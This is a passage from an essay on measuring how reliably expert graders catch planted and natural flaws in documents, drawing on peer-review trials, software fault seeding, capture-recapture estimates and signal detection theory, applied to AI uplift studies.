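Training helped somewhat on the second paper, the first one reviewed after the training. Untrained reviewers found an average of 2.13 major errors, compared with 2.96 for the face-to-face group and 3.14 for the self-taught group. The face-to-face group found 0.83 more errors than the untrained group (95% interval 0.47 to 1.19), and the self-taught group found 1.00 more (0.65 to 1.37). Trained reviewers therefore found about one more of the nine major errors, but still missed about six.

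By the third paper, the mean numbers of errors found were 2.71, 3.18 and 3.37, and the differences were no longer significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for baseline scores and multiple testing. The trained reviewers found slightly more errors than before, but the gap narrowed because the untrained group improved more. Perhaps the third paper's errors were easier to see without training, or the untrained reviewers had learned what to look for from the two earlier test papers.

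Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), a systematic review of ten trials, found only one that measured error detection in a usable way. It reports that trained reviewers detected an average of 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers 2.7, a difference of 0.55 (0.20 to 0.90), and rates this evidence as low-certainty. These numbers appear to come from the *BMJ* trial's third paper, with the two trained groups combined. If so, a small benefit of about six percentage points may have lasted most of a year.

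A grader's confidence after a training session is poor evidence that the session worked. Of the reviewers who attended the workshops, 81% expected their reviews to improve, as did 82% of those who used the package. But their scores on a standard 1-to-5 scale of review quality rose by at most 0.29 relative to the untrained group, less than the 0.4 that the researchers had decided in advance would matter to an editor.

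Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. For the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group and 84% of the face-to-face group recommended it, compared with 76% of the untrained group. Rejection was the right recommendation for a paper this bad, and Schroter and colleagues count the change as an improvement. But training might also have made reviewers harsher towards every paper, and only a control paper without planted errors could have shown whether they were judging better or just being harsher.

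In *Peer review*, Smith (2006), who edited the *BMJ* at the time of the trial, points out that most of the participants had been reviewing for many years and that younger reviewers might have gained more from training. Graders in uplift studies will often be experienced specialists too, so the trial's modest result is probably the better guide to how much training would help them. Developers who do train their graders should do so shortly before grading starts, and then measure the trained graders' detection rate.

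### Picking better reviewers

Selecting graders may be more promising than training them, because reviewers differ widely. On the first *BMJ* paper, the number of major errors found had a mean of 2.58 and a standard deviation of 1.9, according to Houghton. Suppose every reviewer had the same 29% chance of reporting each of the nine errors, independently. The standard deviation would then be only about 1.4. If reviewers have different detection rates, with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the variance of the number found among *n* errors is

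*nμ*(1 − *μ*) + *n*(*n* − 1)*σ*²

With *n* = 9, *μ* = 0.287 and a variance of 1.9², this gives a *σ* of about 0.16. A reviewer one standard deviation above the average would report around 44% of the major errors, and a reviewer one standard deviation below would report around 13%. The model is crude because it treats a reviewer's catches as independent and all errors as equally hard. *σ* also includes differences in effort and in how much reviewers write down. Still, the estimate suggests that a study with two or three graders could get a very different detection rate depending on whom it recruited.

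Journal editors can partly tell which reviewers are good at finding flaws. In *Reliability of editors' subjective quality ratings of peer reviews of manuscripts*, Callaham and colleagues (1998) studied one journal whose editors rated 4,161 reviews by 395 reviewers on a scale from 1 to 5 over three and a half years. Of these reviewers, 124 had also reviewed a fictitious manuscript with known flaws. A reviewer's average rating correlated at 0.53 with the number of flaws they reported, and highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones.

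A correlation of 0.53 means that the ratings account for about 28% of the variation in flaws reported. Some of that correlation may arise because editors are likely to give a high rating to a review that lists many specific criticisms. Still, the ratings predicted flaw detection better than two simpler measures, how often a reviewer recommended acceptance and how often the editor agreed with the reviewer. Both were poorly related to detecting flaws. The weak relationship with editor agreement is a reason for developers running uplift studies to be wary of selecting graders whose verdicts match everyone else's.

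These ratings came from many reviews of real papers. A developer hiring a biologist to grade protocols usually has no such ratings for the candidate and goes by degrees, publications and reputation. Callaham and colleagues did not test whether those credentials are related to detecting flaws. A short seeded-error test before hiring would measure that skill directly.

The correlation also matters for interpreting newer studies of training. For example, *Effectiveness of the researcher-led "Peerspectives" peer review training course*, a before-and-after study of a longer course for doctoral students, uses an editor's overall judgement of their reports as its main outcome. If such a course raises that judgement, it has probably taught something useful, but the improvement wouldn't show whether the students catch more fatal flaws.

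### Four ways to score a catch

All of these percentages depend on what the experimenters count as a catch. There are four reasonable rules:

- **Mention:** the reviewer raises some concern about the flawed passage.
- **Explanation:** the reviewer says correctly what is wrong with it.
- **Fatality:** the reviewer says that the flaw is enough to ruin the plan or the conclusion.
- **Verdict:** the reviewer's overall decision is the one that the flaw calls for.

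The same review can get very different scores depending on which rule is used. Suppose a version of the blood-pressure protocol contains four seeded fatal flaws, and a reviewer writes the comments below and recommends approval after revision.

| Seeded flaw | Reviewer's comment | Mentioned | Explained | Judged fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses can see the next assignment | "A nurse could hold back frail patients until the standard drug comes up, which would make the comparison worthless." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
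| Follow-up lasts six weeks | "Few strokes will happen in six weeks. The authors should list this as a limitation." | Yes | Yes | No |
| The two groups have different tests for stroke | "The passage on diagnosing strokes needs tightening." | Yes | No | No |
| The analysis drops patients who stop taking the new drug | None | No | No | No |

The reviewer mentions three of the four flaws, explains two, and calls one fatal. Judged by her verdict, she catches none, because she approved a plan that would fail. If she had recommended rejection, a simple verdict rule would credit her with all four, including the one she never noticed. Experimenters can avoid this by counting a flaw as caught only if the reviewer bases her verdict on it.

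She may also have assumed that the trial's staff would fix the allocation before recruiting anyone. In that case, she could reasonably answer "approve after revision" even though she knew the plan was broken. Experimenters can prevent this ambiguity by asking reviewers whether the plan would work exactly as written.

The published experiments mostly used lenient scoring rules. Godlee and colleagues counted the weaknesses that reviewers commented on. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019), which compared usual peer review with a checklist tool, combined the comments of all a paper's reviewers and editors, then checked whether "some concern was raised" about each item. That rule credits a vague remark from any one of several people. Reviewers who find only a quarter of the planted weaknesses when any comment counts would do no better if they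 also had to explain each weakness correctly.

The reviewers look much better when judged by their verdicts. The untrained group in the *BMJ* trial reported 24% of the major errors in the second paper, yet 76% of the group recommended rejecting it. This is possible because a reviewer has nine chances to find a reason for rejection in a paper with nine major errors. If a reviewer has a 24% chance of noticing each error independently, the chance of noticing at least one is 1 − 0.76⁹, or about 92%, compared with 24% for a paper with only one such error.

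This is a reason to be careful about defending expert review on the grounds that bad work gets rejected anyway. That may be true of work with many flaws, but the plans that matter most in an uplift study are nearly good enough, and one flaw may decide the verdict.

For a gated rubric, the best measure of detection is the grader's verdict on each gate, because the study's result depends on those verdicts. If a grader writes a perceptive note about a flaw but passes the gate, the step still counts as sound in the study's result. Mention and explanation are still worth scoring separately because they show where the failure occurred. Graders who never mention a flaw may lack the knowledge or time to see it, whereas those who explain it correctly but pass the gate probably need clearer instructions about what a pass means.

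Whichever rule the experimenters choose for what counts as a catch, they have to apply it to clean controls as well. If "needs tightening" counts as a catch when the passage is flawed, the same remark about a sound passage has to count as a false alarm. A lenient rule therefore raises both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate.

### How coders apply the rule

In the *BMJ* trial, two researchers independently counted the major errors reported in each review, without knowing who had written it or which group the reviewer was in. Had they known, they might have interpreted a vague comment more generously when it came from a trained reviewer. Schroter and colleagues used the average of the two counts. The intraclass correlation between the researchers, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.91 for errors but only 0.65 for the quality of the reviews, which suggests that counting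 errors against a list is more repeatable than judging how good a review is.

As with graders, high agreement doesn't make the coders right. Two coders who accept any mention of randomization will agree almost perfectly but give too much credit.

In an experiment with graders, an assistant could remove names, group labels and anything else that identifies the grader, number the reviews at random, and mix the reviews of seeded documents with those of clean controls. A coder who hasn't seen the seed key would then summarize each criticism in a sentence, stating which passage it concerns and what the grader claims is wrong. Two other coders, working separately, would compare the summaries with the key and record the highest level each flaw reaches: not mentioned, mentioned, explained or judged fatal. The experimenters could add the verdicts afterwards, since these need no interpretation. This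 division of work keeps a coder who knows the right answer from reading it into a comment that doesn't contain it.

### Reviewers who stop early

The main objection to these low counts is that reviewers don't list everything they notice. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care health sciences at Oxford, raised it in a 2015 letter to *Times Higher Education*. She was replying to an article in which Smith described sending a paper with eight planted errors to 300 *BMJ* reviewers, none of whom found more than five.

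Greenhalgh was one of those reviewers, though she did not know at the time that the paper was part of an experiment. She recalls telling the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, listing three fatal flaws, and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted fuller comments, which they never requested. She suspects that many others also wrote just enough to "hole the paper below the waterline" before returning to their own work. She also objected to the idea that reviewing is a matter of spotting errors, arguing that it depends on interpretation and judgement.

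A reviewer who reports three of the eight planted flaws and recommends rejection would score 38% if graded on the flaws she mentioned, and full marks if graded on her verdict. The second score is surely the better measure of whether the *BMJ* could rely on her. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some reviewers in their trial may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject a paper.

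The average number of errors reported doesn't show how many the reviewers noticed. A reviewer who notices each of nine errors with probability one third, and writes all of them down, will report three on average. A reviewer who notices 90% of them but stops writing after the third will also report about three. The mean of 3.0 on the last *BMJ* paper fits either case, but the two reviewers would differ greatly in how useful they would be as graders.

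Other results help to separate these explanations. Reviewers who stop early have already found an error, so early stopping cannot explain a score of zero, yet Smith says that some reviewers in the *BMJ*'s experiments spotted none of the errors. Reviewers also do not seem to have rushed their reports. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016), a systematic review with a meta-analysis, gives the mean time per paper in the *BMJ* training trial as 117 minutes for trained reviewers and 108.5 minutes for the others. The standard deviations were large, at about 70 minutes, so some reviewers may well have been as quick as Greenhalgh.

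In both the *BMJ* trial and the experiment by Baxt and colleagues, reviewers who did not recommend rejection reported fewer errors than those who did. In the Baxt experiment, reviewers who recommended revision reported 30% of the major errors, and those who recommended acceptance reported 17%. This comparison is the best test of whether early stopping was the main cause of the low counts. Reviewers who think a paper is publishable, or would be after revision, have no reason to stop at the first few serious errors, because the authors will need to correct all of them. If early stopping were the main cause, these reviewers should have reported more errors than those who recommended rejection.

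This doesn't show that early stopping never happened. Reviewers who noticed little were more likely to be lenient, so the lenient group contains a disproportionate share of the weaker reviewers, and their detection rate can't stand in for everyone's. But their results do limit how much early stopping can explain. Assume that the 82 reviewers in the Baxt experiment who recommended acceptance or revision wrote down every major error they noticed. Assume also, as generously as possible, that all 117 who recommended rejection noticed all ten. The average detection rate is then

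(117 × 100% + 67 × 29.6% + 15 × 17.3%) / 199 ≈ 70%

The true rate in that experiment therefore lay somewhere between the reported 34% and 70%. It could have been 70% only if more than half of the reviewers were perfect, which the results for minor errors make hard to believe. Many of the reviewers who recommended rejection evidently kept listing mistakes after deciding the paper was beyond saving, since they reported 25% of the minor errors, slightly more than the 22% reported by those who recommended revision.

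A similar calculation works for biased randomization in the first *BMJ* paper. Of the reviewers who went on to later papers, 70% recommended rejecting this paper, as did 58% of those who dropped out. At least 30% of all the reviewers therefore did not recommend rejecting it, and more than 60% of these did not report the biased randomization. So at least 18% of all the reviewers missed the error that reviewers found most often, and early stopping does not explain these misses.

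Early stopping might also have distorted the comparison between groups, although Schroter and colleagues expected it to affect all three equally. The trained groups recommended rejection more often, which gave them more occasions to stop, so the counts may understate the effect of training on their ability to notice errors.

Planting only one fatal flaw in each document removes most of this uncertainty. A grader who finds the flaw and stops reading still gets full credit, and a grader who doesn't report it can't have omitted it just because their list was already long enough. Greenhalgh's kind of review, which is short and focuses on what invalidates the paper, would be scored fairly.

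A grader can still stop because of something other than the planted error, such as a natural error or a sound passage that looks wrong. The specialists' search for natural errors removes much of the first risk, and the false-alarm rate on the clean controls shows how common the second is. Gated rubrics also help because the grader has to give an answer for every gate, although a grader who has already decided that a plan is hopeless may check the remaining gates less carefully.

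The drawback of planting only one error in each paper is the reading time. Forty errors fit in five papers if each holds eight or nine, but require forty papers if each holds one. The *BMJ* reviewers spent about 110 minutes on a paper. At that rate, each grader would need about 73 hours instead of about 9, before reading any clean controls. Few specialists will agree to that, so an experiment of this kind will usually have to divide the papers among several graders and estimate the panel's detection rate more precisely than any one grader's.

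## Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

The *BMJ* reviewers missed about 70% of the major errors that researchers had written into the test papers. An editor would rather know how many errors they miss in ordinary submissions, and a developer running an uplift study needs to know the same about its graders. Getting from seeded errors to natural ones takes a short argument:

1. The graders report a share *d* of the seeded errors.
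2. Seeded errors are, on average, as hard for these graders to catch as natural errors.
3. Therefore, the graders report about a share *d* of the natural errors.

The experiment measures *d*, so premise 1 is as reliable as the scoring rule and the number of seeds allow. The experiment assumes premise 2, the resemblance premise, without testing it. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* (Cameron, 2013) states the same assumption for software testing: the share of planted faults that testers find indicates how well they test overall only if the planted faults are representative of actual ones.

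The premise requires only that the same graders, working under the same conditions, be as likely on average to detect seeded errors as natural ones, even if the two kinds look different.

Planted flaws could be easier or harder to detect than natural ones. An experimenter who plants a flaw knows the right answer and changes it, whereas people who make natural errors often believe what they have written. Votipka, Mazurek and Hicks (2020) reviewed code from 94 teams in a secure-programming contest. Many of the competitors were experienced and had just finished 24 weeks of security courses, yet the teams introduced 182 vulnerabilities, mostly because they misunderstood security concepts. An author with a misconception may build the whole document around it, and a grader who shares the misconception will accept it. Natural errors of this kind are probably harder to catch than planted ones.

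But a participant with no training may make crude mistakes that no experimenter would think to plant. Screening also changes how hard the planted flaws are to detect. Dropping flaws that experts dispute removes some of the hardest ones, and replacing flaws that prove too easy, as Litvak did, removes the easiest.

### Mills's estimator

Harlan Mills, a software engineer at IBM, proposed in 1972 to use planted faults to estimate how many real ones a program contains. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) describes his method as the first use in software engineering of a technique that biologists use to count animals. Biologists mark some animals, release them, and see what share of the next catch has marks, and Mills's planted faults correspond to the marked animals.

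Suppose the experimenters plant *S* faults and the testers find *s* of them, along with *n* natural faults. The unknown is *N*, the total number of natural faults. The testers found a share *s*/*S* of the planted faults and *n*/*N* of the natural ones. If both kinds are equally hard to find, these shares should be about equal:

*n*/*N* ≈ *s*/*S*, so *N* ≈ *n* × *S*/*s*

For example, if testers find 15 of 20 planted faults and 30 natural ones, the estimate is 30 × 20/15 = 40 natural faults, of which 10 remain in the program.

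If the testers catch only half of the natural faults, the 30 they found came from a total of 60, so 30 remain, three times as many as the formula indicates. The table repeats the calculation for other natural detection rates, with the testers finding 15 of 20 planted faults and 30 natural ones in every row.

| True detection rate for natural faults | Natural faults in the program | Natural faults remaining |
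|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33 | 3 |
| 75% (same as the planted faults) | 40 | 10 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 |
| 25% | 120 | 90 |

The testers' results don't show which row is true. The number of remaining faults, which matters most to whoever decides whether to release the program, is also more sensitive to the assumption than the total is.

Chance adds a separate error. Finding 15 of 20 planted faults is compatible with a true detection rate from about 53% to 89% (95% interval), which by itself puts the estimated total between about 34 and 56. Planting more faults narrows this range but doesn't correct for a mismatch between planted and natural faults. Even with hundreds of planted faults, the estimate could be precise but wrong by a factor of two.

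If the experimenters know how large the mismatch is, they can allow for it, but its size is hard to find out. Let *r* be the detection rate for natural faults divided by the rate for planted ones. The estimate becomes *n* × *S*/(*r* × *s*). In the example with a natural rate of 50%, *r* is 2/3 and the formula gives the correct total of 60. Lloyd, Yip and Chan (1999), in *Estimating the Number of Faults*, note that estimators of this type perform satisfactorily when the ratio is known and constant.

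### Artificial and real faults in software

Software researchers disagree about whether planted faults are too easy or too hard to find. According to Briand and colleagues, Musa and others argued in a 1984 book that Mills's approach is inaccurate because it is difficult to plant faults that resemble natural ones, and that planted faults are much easier to find.

Practical constraints can contribute to the difference between planted and natural flaws. McConnell (1997), in *Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking*, recommends creating each planted fault by adding only one or two lines of code, so that the programmers can safely remove it before release. This rule makes sense for a company that will sell the program, but it excludes faults that come from a mistaken design and run through many parts of the code. An experimenter who plants flaws in a copy of a clinical trial protocol doesn't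 need to keep them small, since no one will use the altered copy.

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, found the opposite of what Musa had argued. They compared how often sets of automated tests exposed real faults, faults that researchers had planted by hand, and "mutants", which a program creates through small mechanical changes such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. The mutants were about as easy to expose as the real faults, but the hand-planted faults seemed harder. One likely reason is that the researchers who had planted them for an earlier study discarded those that too many tests caught. Experimenters who adjust the difficulty of planted flaws to make a test informative therefore have a weaker claim that those flaws represent natural ones.

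*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) used a larger sample of 357 real faults from five open-source programs. For 73% of these faults, changing a set of tests to expose the real fault also made the tests catch more mutants. Mutants were therefore a useful guide to most of the real faults, but did not show whether tests could catch the other 27%.

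These results are about tests that run the program, so they apply only loosely to people who read documents. A test exposes a fault if the fault changes the output, even when it is hard to see in the text, whereas a reader has to understand that something is wrong. A single reversed sign deep in a calculation may make every test fail and still escape most readers. Experiments in which people read code are more relevant to graders.

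### Planted vulnerabilities in code review

In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's proposed change before it becomes part of the program. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them working developers, to review a change of about 140 lines to a system that manages employees' holidays. Of these, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The participants didn't know the study was about security.

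The researchers planted one of two vulnerabilities at random. Both came from failing to check what a user enters. In one version, the program pasted the user's text into a database command, so an attacker could add their own instructions. This flaw is called SQL injection, and textbooks cover it. In the other, the program accepted negative numbers, so an employee who "bought" minus five days of holiday would receive money instead of paying it. Both versions also contained an ordinary bug, which the researchers used to check that participants were making an effort.

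| Planted fault | Found in first review | Found after a warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (80 reviewers) | 52 (65%) | 13 | 15 |
| Negative quantity (66 reviewers) | 14 (21%) | 7 | 45 |
| Ordinary bug (all 146 reviewers) | 76 (52%) | 0 | 70 |

Similar reviewers reading nearly the same code had a detection rate of 65%, 52% or 21%, depending on the fault. Two senior developers had checked the change, and the researchers considered the negative quantity fault simple to find and fix, but it did not follow a familiar pattern. By contrast, many of those who found the SQL injection said that it was common and easy to notice, or that they had seen it before.

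This matters because experimenters are likely to think of textbook flaws first. Suppose they plant only SQL injection, while the natural faults are all like the negative quantity. Reviewers would find 65% of the seeds and 21% of the natural faults, so Mills's formula would give about a third of the true total. Allocating patients by odd and even dates, as in the blood-pressure protocol, is also a textbook flaw, and graders who catch it every time might still miss a flaw that no course warns about.

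#### Telling reviewers what to look for

After the first review, Braz and colleagues told the participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming its type, and invited those who had missed it to look again. This time, 13 of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative quantity found that. Several said they had been looking for other kinds of problems and needed the reminder to think about security. But a second look might have helped even without the warning.

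A later experiment separated the two effects by giving the instructions before the only review. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 150 participants to four groups. One group received no special instructions, and the other three were asked to look for security problems. Of those three, one also received a general security checklist and another a short checklist tailored to the change. The planted vulnerabilities were an error message that revealed sensitive information and an outdated encryption method.

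Participants whom the researchers asked to focus on security were "eight times more likely" to detect vulnerabilities, but this phrase may overstate the difference in detection rates. In the 2021 paper, "seven times more likely" referred to an odds ratio of 6.9, although the detection rate of 65% was only about three times the other rate of 21%. If the later figure is also an odds ratio, it would correspond to a rise from, say, 20% to 67%, which is still a large effect for one instruction. Neither checklist improved significantly on the instruction, even though the tailored one was written for the specific vulnerabilities in that change.

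Seeded errors can also differ from natural flaws in whether the rubric prompts graders to check for them. If experimenters use the rubric's gates as their list of possible flaws, a gate covers every seeded error, but some natural flaws may not be covered by any. *d* would then be too high for those natural flaws. Experimenters can measure the difference by planting some flaws that no gate covers and reporting the detection rate for them separately.

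#### Experience

There is only weak evidence that experienced reviewers catch both familiar and unfamiliar flaws, which would make resemblance matter less. In the 2021 experiment, after the researchers controlled for other factors, years of professional experience did not significantly predict who found the vulnerability in the first review. Reviewing code often and thinking about vulnerabilities while writing code did predict it, though participants reported both habits themselves. The statistical model included over twenty variables for 146 people, so it could have missed a modest effect of experience.

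Braz and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which reviewers did poorly even though their only task was to find security faults. Thirty hired developers searched a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate. Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, which suggests that high scorers differ from low scorers partly in how readily they report a suspicion. Without clean controls, an experimenter could mistake that readiness for skill.

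### Estimating the total from two reviewers' overlap

Realistic flaws are hard to plant, so researchers have looked for methods that don't need planted flaws. In one method, called capture-recapture, two reviewers read the same document independently, and researchers use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many flaws remain undetected. The less the findings overlap, the more flaws both reviewers have probably missed.

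Suppose one grader finds 12 flaws in a set of trial protocols, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws. The second grader caught 6 of the first grader's 12, or half. If he also catches half of all the flaws, his 10 finds imply a total of 20:

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂/*m* = 12 × 10/6 = 20

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of flaws that the two graders found, and *m* is the number that both found. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, derive the same result from a table with one unknown cell.

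| | Second grader found it | Second grader missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **First grader found it** | 6 | 6 |
| **First grader missed it** | 4 | ? |

If the graders catch flaws independently, the second grader should have the same odds of catching a flaw whether or not the first grader caught it. The odds are 6 to 6 in the top row, so they should be 4 to 4 in the bottom row. The missing number, flaws missed by both, is therefore 4, and at least one grader found the other 16.

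The formula tends to be inaccurate when the numbers are small. Chapman's correction, (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, gives 19.4 here. It also works when the graders have no finds in common, a case in which the simpler formula would divide by zero. In El-Emam and Laitenberger's simulations, Chapman's version was the best of six estimators for deciding whether a document needs a second inspection.

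#### Flaws that are hard for everyone

The method needs no seeds, but it also assumes a resemblance, namely that the flaws the first grader found are as easy for the second grader to catch as the flaws the first grader missed. This is false if some flaws are harder than others for every grader.

Suppose the protocols in the example contain another 10 flaws that neither grader can see. The lists still have 12 and 10 entries with 6 in common, so the estimate is still 20, but the true total is 30.

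Less extreme differences have the same effect. If 20 flaws are easy and 20 are hard, and each of two graders catches an easy flaw with probability 0.8 and a hard one with probability 0.2, then each grader finds on average 16 easy flaws and 4 hard ones, or 20 in all. Both graders find 20 × 0.8² + 20 × 0.2² = 13.6 of the same flaws on average, so the estimated total is 20 × 20/13.6, or about 29. Together they have found about 26 different flaws, so the estimate implies that 3 remain, but nearly 14 do.

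To see why this happens in general, let *p* and *q* be the two graders' chances of catching a particular flaw. Averaged over all the flaws, the expected numbers give

estimate ≈ *N* × mean(*p*) × mean(*q*) / mean(*pq*)

When the flaws that are hard for one grader are also hard for the other, mean(*pq*) is larger than mean(*p*) × mean(*q*), and the estimate is below *N*. The overlap is large because both graders found the same easy flaws, so the formula underestimates how many flaws remain. The bias reverses if the graders specialize. A statistician and a cardiologist reading the blood-pressure protocol would find few of the same flaws, and the estimate would be too high.

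In practice, the shared difficulty seems to have the larger effect. Briand and colleagues tested six estimators of the total number of defects, using data from NASA software professionals who had inspected eight versions of requirements documents containing between 15 and 29 known defects. The estimates were generally too low, and with fewer than four inspectors no estimator was accurate enough to be useful. With three inspectors, the best estimator was still 27% too low in the median case.

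For four or more inspectors, Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife estimator, which allows flaws to differ in difficulty. In its simplest form, it takes the number of different flaws found and adds (*k* − 1)/*k* times the number that only one of the *k* inspectors found. If four graders find 20 different flaws, and 8 of these were each found by only one grader, the estimate is 20 + 8 × 3/4 = 26. The reasoning is that when many flaws were each found by only one grader, there are probably others that no grader found. The estimate does not include flaws that no grader could detect.

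False alarms are another problem because they inflate the estimate. This didn't happen with the NASA data because the researchers had a list of the defects. If two of the second grader's unshared finds in the first example are sound passages, he has only 8 real finds, and the estimate falls from 20 to 16. Someone therefore has to check every reported flaw before applying the formula.

#### Using both methods

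McConnell recommends combining planted faults with capture-recapture, arguing that several methods together give more confidence than any one alone. In his invented example, testers find 31 of 50 planted faults and 600 natural ones, which gives an estimated total of about 967 natural faults. Capture-recapture, which splits the same 600 finds into two overlapping pools, gives 933.

The agreement is only weakly reassuring, because both methods can agree closely on a number that is far too low. If some natural faults are very hard to find, planted faults will probably be easier to find on average, and the seeding estimate will be too low. The same hard faults will also make the capture-recapture estimate too low. A large disagreement would be more informative, since it would show that at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

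One advantage of seeded errors over capture-recapture is that they can reveal a blind spot all the graders share, because the experimenters know a seed exists even if every grader misses it. This works only if the experimenters think to plant a flaw there.

### Checking the resemblance

The most direct way to make seeded flaws resemble natural ones is to copy natural ones. Before the inspections of the NASA documents, the experimenters put back mistakes that had been made during the documents' development, some of which had been found only in later phases of the project. For an uplift study, experimenters could collect protocols that novices had written for a harmless procedure, have specialists search them for fatal flaws without a time limit, and copy those flaws into sound protocols.

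Natural flaws can be scarce. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) reports 413 vulnerable changes among 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects, or about one in 650. Natural flaws are more common in uplift studies because a single plan often contains several, as in the Mythos Preview trial.

Copying natural flaws still favours those that somebody noticed. If the experimenters take their seeds from graders' past reports, at least one grader has already caught each kind of flaw they plant, so the detection rate will probably be too high. Flaws found another way, such as when someone followed the protocol and it failed, are a better source.

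Experimenters can also match the seeds to natural flaws by type. Suppose graders catch 90% of seeded allocation flaws, 60% of follow-up flaws and 30% of analysis flaws in clinical trial protocols. With equal numbers of each, the overall detection rate is 60%. If only 20% of natural flaws concern allocation, 30% concern follow-up and 50% concern the analysis, the rate that applies to them is

0.2 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% + 0.5 × 30% = 51%

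Lloyd and colleagues similarly suggest sorting faults into more uniform groups when some are easier to detect than others.

Experimenters can only match the types of flaw they know about. *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2023) observes that research on code review often focuses on known vulnerabilities and neglects the coding weaknesses that can lead to them. Matching by broad type may also be too coarse. SQL injection and the negative quantity both belong to the type "improper input validation", yet reviewers found one three times as often as the other. Matching by how familiar a flaw is, and by what a grader has to work out to see it, might work better than matching by subject.

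To test the resemblance premise, the experimenters have to compare the graders' detection rate for seeds with their rate for natural flaws, because neither copying nor matching shows whether the premise is true. After the graders have finished, a panel with more time searches the same submissions for natural flaws without seeing the graders' comments. If the panel finds 40 natural fatal flaws and the graders had reported 22 of them, the natural detection rate is 55%. If the same graders caught 75% of the seeds, the ratio *r* would be 55/75, or about 0.73, and the experimenters could use it to adjust the trial's result.

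With 40 flaws, the 95% interval for the detection rate for natural flaws runs from about 40% to 69%, so the comparison can reveal only a large mismatch. The panel will also miss some flaws, probably ones that the graders missed too, which makes the 55% too high. If the procedure is harmless, the experimenters can reduce this bias by having people carry out some of the plans that the graders passed and finding out why any of them failed.

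## How rarity and knowing about the test change detection

Seeded errors that closely resemble natural ones can still give the wrong detection rate if graders read differently during the test. Graders may search less thoroughly when flaws are rare, or take more care when they know they are being checked. Most of the evidence on both effects comes from radiologists and from volunteers doing visual search tasks in laboratories. Researchers usually analyse it with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell flawed items from sound ones from the willingness to call an item flawed.

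### Ability and willingness

In signal detection theory, each item makes the grader suspicious to some degree, and the grader reports the item if that suspicion exceeds a threshold. Flawed items arouse more suspicion on average, but some of them look fine and some sound items look suspicious, so no threshold separates the two perfectly. A grader who lowers the threshold catches more flaws and raises more false alarms.

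The standard version assumes that suspicion follows one bell curve for sound items and another, equally wide, for flawed ones. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the grader's sensitivity, written *d*′ and pronounced "d-prime". The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A grader with a positive criterion is reluctant to report flaws, and one with a negative criterion reports them readily. If *H* is the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then

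*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1.

Suppose two graders check clinical trial protocols gate by gate, and each catches 80% of the seeded flaws.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 40% |
| Sensitivity, *d*′ | 2.12 | 1.09 |
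| Criterion, *c* | 0.22 | −0.29 |

Grader B matches A's detection rate only because he also objects to a lot of sound work. If he raised his threshold until his false-alarm rate fell to 10%, he would catch only about 43% of the flaws. Even A would fail an average of 1.8 gates in a flawless 18-gate protocol, and B would fail 7.2. In the Mythos Preview trial, Anthropic counts a mean below 1.8 failures as notable, so perfect protocols graded by A would average right at that cutoff.

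### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

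Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that many later experiments found similar increases in misses when targets are rare, and that the cause is mostly a change in criterion rather than sensitivity. False alarms usually fall as misses rise. On a leading account, searchers demand more evidence before calling something a target and give up sooner when they haven't found one.

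This caution is reasonable if the aim is to make as few mistakes as possible. When a share *p* of the items are flawed and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the criterion that minimizes mistakes is

*c* = ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*] / *d*′

The table applies this to a grader with A's sensitivity of 2.12.

| Share of gates that are flawed | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 14% |
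| 24% | 70% | 5% |
| 10% | 51% | 2% |
| 1% | 14% | under 0.1% |

The grader is equally skilled in every row. Real people seem to adjust less than this, since the volunteers in the tool search still found 70% of the rarest targets. But the middle rows are relevant to uplift studies, where the Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures across 18 gates (24%) and Anthropic's mark is 1.8 (10%). As models improve and flaws become rarer, graders may catch a smaller share of them, which would make the plans look better still.

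#### Cancers inserted into routine screening

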